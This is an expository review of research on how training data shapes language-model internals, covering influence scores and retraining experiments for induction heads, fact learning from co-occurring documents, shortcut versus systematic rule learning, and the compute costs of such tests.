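Chen and colleagues mainly studied induction heads, which raise the probability of B after "A B ... A". Suppose the text so far is "lamp seven river lamp". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, so the activation at "seven" encodes that the previous token was "lamp". At the second "lamp", the induction head uses this information to attend to "seven" and raises the probability that "seven" comes next.

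Random sequences like this one already rule out one shortcut explanation, that the head relies on memorized n-grams. No n-gram table built from the training corpus would predict "seven" after "lamp", so a head that copies correctly here must be using the prompt.

The method works as follows:

1. Generate random sequences of tokens and repeat each one. Wherever a token has occurred before, find the token that followed it last time and calculate how much the head's output directly adds to that token's score as the next token. Add these amounts up within each sequence and average over sequences to get the head's score, f.
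2. Compute the gradient of f for the head's own parameters only. In the smallest model, that is about 16,000 parameters out of 14 million.
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss on each training sample, for the same parameters.
4. Estimate the curvature for these parameters with EK-FAC, and combine it with the two gradients in the usual influence formula.
5. Rank the samples. A high score means that more weight on the sample should make the head copy more strongly.

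For previous-token heads, f is the average share of attention that goes to the preceding token in random text.

Chen and colleagues calculated these scores for the part of training when each head formed. This partly addresses the concern that influence estimates for a finished model miss how its circuits developed.

### Deleting and repeating the most influential text

They trained four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, saving checkpoints far more often than the original developers had. The strongest induction head in each model formed within the first 2,000 training steps. They scored every training sample from that period, 0.8 million to 1.2 million per model.

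They then repeated the training with roughly the top tenth of the samples either deleted or duplicated. Deleting a sample meant not updating the model's parameters on it. Deletion delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplication made them form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar.

The top samples for the smallest model were repetitive. They included LaTeX source, program code, database rows, an XML file of colour settings with long recurring strings, and the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times. A developer might well filter out some of this text as junk.

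*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses two surface statistics, frequency and reliability, to predict the emergence of induction heads. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. Copying improves a model's predictions only when repeats are reliable. In "the cat saw the cat run", two of the six tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 1/3. The second "the" is again followed by "cat", but the second "cat" is followed by "run" instead of "saw", so the reliability is 1/2.

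But simple repetition does not fully explain the influence scores. Chen and colleagues also duplicated control samples that matched the influential ones in their two- and three-token sequences, entropy and subject area, and the influential samples still had a larger effect. The difference might come from how far apart the repetitions are or how long they continue, but the experiment doesn't show this.

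Another experiment suggests that the structure of the text matters more than its content. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the smallest model's top 2,000 samples and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding the generated text raised the induction-head score by 10% to 16% in all four models. In the largest model, patterns taken from the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns taken from the largest model itself. Small models may therefore be good substitutes for larger ones for finding text that speeds up a head's development, at least within this narrow range of sizes.

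### Why the heads form anyway

The heads did not depend on the influential samples to form. When Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated these samples, the heads formed at different speeds but eventually reached similar strength.

The influential samples were also spread evenly through the period, although the heads formed suddenly. Samples from earlier or later in training could replace those from the middle of the transition. The induction head kept developing when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples.

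This makes sense if the cause is a pattern that occurs throughout the corpus. The remaining 5% of samples still contain plenty of repetition, so a better test is to remove the pattern itself from all the text. *Patterning* (2026) reports that suppressing induction patterns in the training data of a small language model completely prevented the circuit from forming.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) similarly trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text from the Pile, but ignored its loss on every token it could have predicted from an earlier matching pair of tokens. These made up 31.7% of the tokens. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever put more than 80% of its attention on the token to be copied,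 compared with 12 in the normal model.

After 5,000 steps, accuracy on the random sequences was 13.3% when the researchers masked the copyable tokens, 93.5% when they masked the same number of random tokens, and 93.7% with normal training. The loss of copying ability was therefore caused by which tokens were masked, not just by the smaller amount of training.

Induction heads therefore seem to come from repetition across the whole corpus. Influence scores can identify documents where repetition is especially dense, but calling those documents the source of the head would be misleading. Likewise, deleting the most influential documents about people with Swedish names might delay name bias without preventing it.

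The text also doesn't fully determine which head takes on the role. Şahin and colleagues took activations containing previous-token information from a partly trained model and inserted them into the same model before any training. Some later heads immediately attended slightly more to the correct token, with the highest score rising from 0.076 to 0.122. Those heads were among the five strongest at the end of normal training, so their random starting values seem to have given them an advantage.

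### Induction heads and learning from context

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to improve later predictions. It calls part of its evidence only suggestive because that part covers few tasks.

Chen and colleagues tested this with their altered models. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50, so a more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. The score improved when duplicated samples sped up the development of induction heads and worsened when deletion held it back. They consider this direct causal evidence for the proposed link but accept that there could be confounders.

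The data is a possible confounder. The experiment changed the training text rather than the head, and repetitive text could improve other components that help the model use context. The measure is also a problem because later tokens have more earlier text to copy from, so a model can improve its score by copying alone.

Şahin and colleagues provide good evidence that copying does dominate such measures. They used a similar one, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This score improved suddenly in the normally trained model but got worse in the model trained without copyable tokens. When they counted only positions where copying could not help, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly.

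They also gave both models 34 tasks that require more than copying. One prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then expects Cairo for Egypt. The model with suppressed copying averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. In some tasks, the right answer appears in one of the examples, so a model can succeed by copying it. When they excluded such cases, the model with suppressed copying did better, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

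Chen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that repetitive text speeds up the development of both induction heads and copying from context, but poor evidence that other kinds of in-context learning depend on induction heads. Şahin and colleagues' results don't rule out that the heads contribute, because some copying ability remained and both models had low accuracy on many tasks.

### Limits of tracing one head

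The method counts only a sample's direct effect on the chosen head's own parameters. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, so a sample that strengthens a previous-token head should also help the induction head, but the method does not count this contribution.

Following a single head can also be misleading. In the smallest model, altering the data changed each head's induction score by at most about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. A researcher who measured only that head could conclude that the model was losing its ability to copy, when other heads might have been taking over the copying.

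Chen and colleagues also ranked training samples for induction heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively. The top-ranked samples had a looser kind of repetition, such as alphabetical word lists, tables of months and lists of television episodes. They did not retrain these models because it would have taken too much compute, so there is no direct evidence that this text affected the heads.

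In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) extend the approach to a model's refusals without assuming a known circuit. They fitted a linear formula that predicts refusals from 75 sparse-autoencoder features, then estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the formula. The formula classified only 64% to 70% of prompts correctly, 2 to 14 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. The work concerns fine-tuning data, so it does not show how pretraining produced the features.

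### Rewriting part of a model's training history

Retraining can also test whether co-occurrence teaches a model facts. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, divide such a test into three stages:

1. Select test items. For example, choose facts that the model gets wrong at one checkpoint but right at the next and at every later checkpoint examined.
2. Match documents to them. In the text the model read between the two checkpoints, find the documents that might have taught it these facts, such as those that mention both the subject and the answer.
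3. Intervene and retrain. Replace those documents with unrelated ones, return to the earlier checkpoint, repeat the training and compare the results.

The experiment tested OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on facts such as Paris being the capital of France. It replaced the documents that contained both names in a fact, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in the stretch. Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always choosing the most common answer. If the models had learned the facts only from co-occurrences in that stretch, accuracy should have fallen to that baseline.

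The researchers then replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the documents. This completely prevented the models from learning the selected facts in that stretch, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

They also tried to make the models learn facts sooner by taking documents with both names from the next stretch of training and showing them earlier. Accuracy on those facts rose well above the baseline but didn't reach 100%, even though the models had learned all of them by the next checkpoint in the original training.

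Several things could explain why deletion did not remove more of the learning. The models had been trained earlier on text about the same people and places, and they could have combined information from several documents or learned from text that used other names. Nadkarni and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

### Questions without two obvious names

Many exam questions can't be reduced to a pair of names, so Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to match documents to them. For each question, they either replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents in the stretch or moved 1,000 such documents into it from the next stretch. The table gives accuracy in per cent with BM25, the word-matching formula. "Learned" questions are those the model had just learned, and "later" questions are those it originally learned by the next checkpoint.

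| Model and test | Learned, same data | Learned, documents removed | Later, same data | Later, documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 20.4 | 47.1 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 59.4 |

Always choosing the most common answer would score 25% to 28%. Even the largest drops left accuracy well above this, so the retrieved documents do not account for all the learning. A neural search method that matches texts by meaning had less effect than BM25 in every comparison.

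Part of the reason is that the search methods often found the wrong documents. In samples of the matched documents, GPT-5 classified 10% to 61% as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and matching method.

The columns for unchanged data also show how noisy the test is. The original run got every "learned" question right and every "later" question wrong by definition, so an exact repeat would have scored 100% and 0%. Retraining on the same data gave 78% to 90% on the "learned" questions and 12% to 21% on the "later" ones. The researchers attribute the difference to distributing the work across GPUs.

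The smaller gains from adding documents are hard to interpret. The "later" questions were chosen because the model got them wrong, so any disturbance to training could move its score towards the level of guessing. This could explain the small model's results on MMLU and OpenBookQA, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the larger model's gains of 40 and 48 points.

### Does deletion distinguish an association from a fact?

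These experiments show that documents about a pair of names help a model answer questions about that pair. But deletion, like influence scores, can't distinguish a stored fact from a mere association between the names, because removing the documents that give Lindgren's birthplace should weaken both.

One of Nadkarni and colleagues' additional tests narrows the possibilities. They used replacement documents that expressed the same kind of relation between other names, rather than random ones. For Lindgren, these would be documents about other people's birthplaces. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so more examples of the relation did not make up for the missing text about the specific pair.

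For a sharper test, a researcher could rewrite the sentences about Lindgren's birthplace to say that her books sell well in Sweden, then retrain the model. This would remove the fact but keep the co-occurrence. If accuracy fell as much as it did after deletion, co-occurrence alone would not be enough to produce the answer. To test for name bias, the researcher could instead leave the documents about Lindgren unchanged and replace other Swedes' names with names that do not sound Swedish.

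### Deleting the evidence from the whole corpus

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of earlier text by training from scratch. They first counted the documents that mention both the main subject and the answer of each trivia question, using software that links different names for the same thing. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

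A question about an obscure subject might be harder for other reasons, so the researchers tested the link by retraining. They grouped questions by their number of relevant documents, sampled 100 from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4, a large web corpus. This removed about 30% of the corpus. They then compared a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining text with one trained on the full corpus.

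The model trained on less text did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that originally had few, so accuracy could not drop much on those.

This evidence that the documents matter over a whole training run is stronger than Nadkarni and colleagues', but less precise. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the matched documents by hand. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

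The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training could have hurt performance on those questions too. A third model, trained without a random 30% of the corpus, would have separated the effect of deleting those documents from the effect of shorter training.

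### When training data favours a shortcut or a systematic rule

The most informative retraining tests use inputs on which the shortcut and the proposed mechanism give different answers. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) did this by training small transformers to turn statements into questions. A model could use the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or follow the correct rule and move the auxiliary of the main clause.

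Both rules give the right answer for every question in the training data, but they differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the shortcut gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

The models also learned to copy statements, and the researchers varied which ones. Some had a clause in the middle of the main clause, like "who doesn't sing" above. Without any such statements, none of the 50 models, each trained from a different random starting point, learned the correct rule. When all the copied statements had this structure, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. All the models scored 100% on ordinary test questions, so those scores would not have revealed the difference.

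The diversity of the data had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues measured it as the number of different sentence structures among the copied statements, and here all of those statements had a clause in the middle:

- With fewer than 5 structures, models applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen, which suggests memorisation.
- With 5 to 20, their accuracy on the decisive questions swung up and down during training.
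- With at least 50, they reliably learned the correct rule.

However, when 99% of the copied statements lacked the middle clause, greater diversity among the remaining 1% led models to adopt the shortcut consistently, rather than the correct rule. Diversity made the models apply one general rule, and the most common type of sentence determined which rule.

With mixed data, the outcome also depended on chance. Among the models whose accuracy settled, some always used the correct rule and others never did, even when trained on the same mixture. A researcher who trained one model on each version of the data could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the data. *Patterning* also reports that, in a task about balanced parentheses, giving certain training samples more weight changed how often models learned each of two possible algorithms.

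These results show that training data can determine whether a model learns a shortcut or a systematic rule. They may not transfer directly to large language models, since Qin and colleagues' models had four or six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words.

### What else changes when documents disappear

Deleting documents changes more than the pattern under study. Removing the documents that mention both Lindgren and Sweden also makes "Sweden" rarer, which could make the model less likely to give it as an answer about any person. One control would be to delete the same number of documents that mention Sweden but not Lindgren. Deletion can also change the mix of subjects and writing styles. Nadkarni and colleagues reduced some of these differences by matching replacements by length, and over 96% had exactly the same number of tokens as what they replaced.

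A smaller edit, such as swapping the names in a sentence, disturbs the corpus less but may have no measurable effect.

Deletion can also leave indirect evidence in the data, as it did for the circle of months in word vectors. A model might still learn that Lindgren was Swedish from documents that mention Småland or her Swedish publisher but never the word "Sweden". Getting the same answer after deletion therefore does not show that the model used a richer mechanism.

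Short tests also cannot distinguish a delay in learning from a permanent loss. Nadkarni and colleagues measured whether a model had learned a fact by a particular checkpoint. A model that failed might have learned it soon afterwards, just as the induction heads caught up after Chen and colleagues deleted the samples that most influenced them. Researchers have to continue training for much longer to find out.

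### What retraining costs

Full retraining takes so much compute that researchers have to limit model size, training length or the number of runs. The table compares the tests.

| Study | Models | Change to the data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 4 or 6 layers | Different types of sentence | Full runs from 50 starting points |
| Chen and colleagues | 14 to 160 million parameters | About a tenth of samples masked or duplicated | Within the first 2,000 steps |
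| Şahin and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 31.7% of tokens ignored | 41.7 billion tokens |
| Kandpal and colleagues | 4.8 billion parameters | About 30% of the corpus removed | One pass through the corpus |
| Nadkarni and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion parameters | 0.5% to 44% of documents replaced | 500 or 150 steps |

Even Chen and colleagues' small models took about 800 GPU-hours in total, including evaluation. Nadkarni and colleagues used such short runs that they could repeat each experiment three to five times, but for the same reason they could not rule out an effect of earlier text.

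Running many pretraining experiments within a single training run reduces the compute needed for each one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) takes this approach, and its released models have between 179 million and 2.7 billion parameters. It works best for changes that are unlikely to affect one another, such as edits to the documents about two unrelated people. It would suit a test of name bias less well, because replacing thousands of names could affect many other experiments in the same run.

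Another option is to retrain a small, fully open model. Five full training runs of the smallest Olmicro model on the original corpus and five on an altered one would take about ten days in total on one machine with eight GPUs. That would be enough to check whether changing the data has lasting effects larger than the variation between runs, though only for a model of that size.
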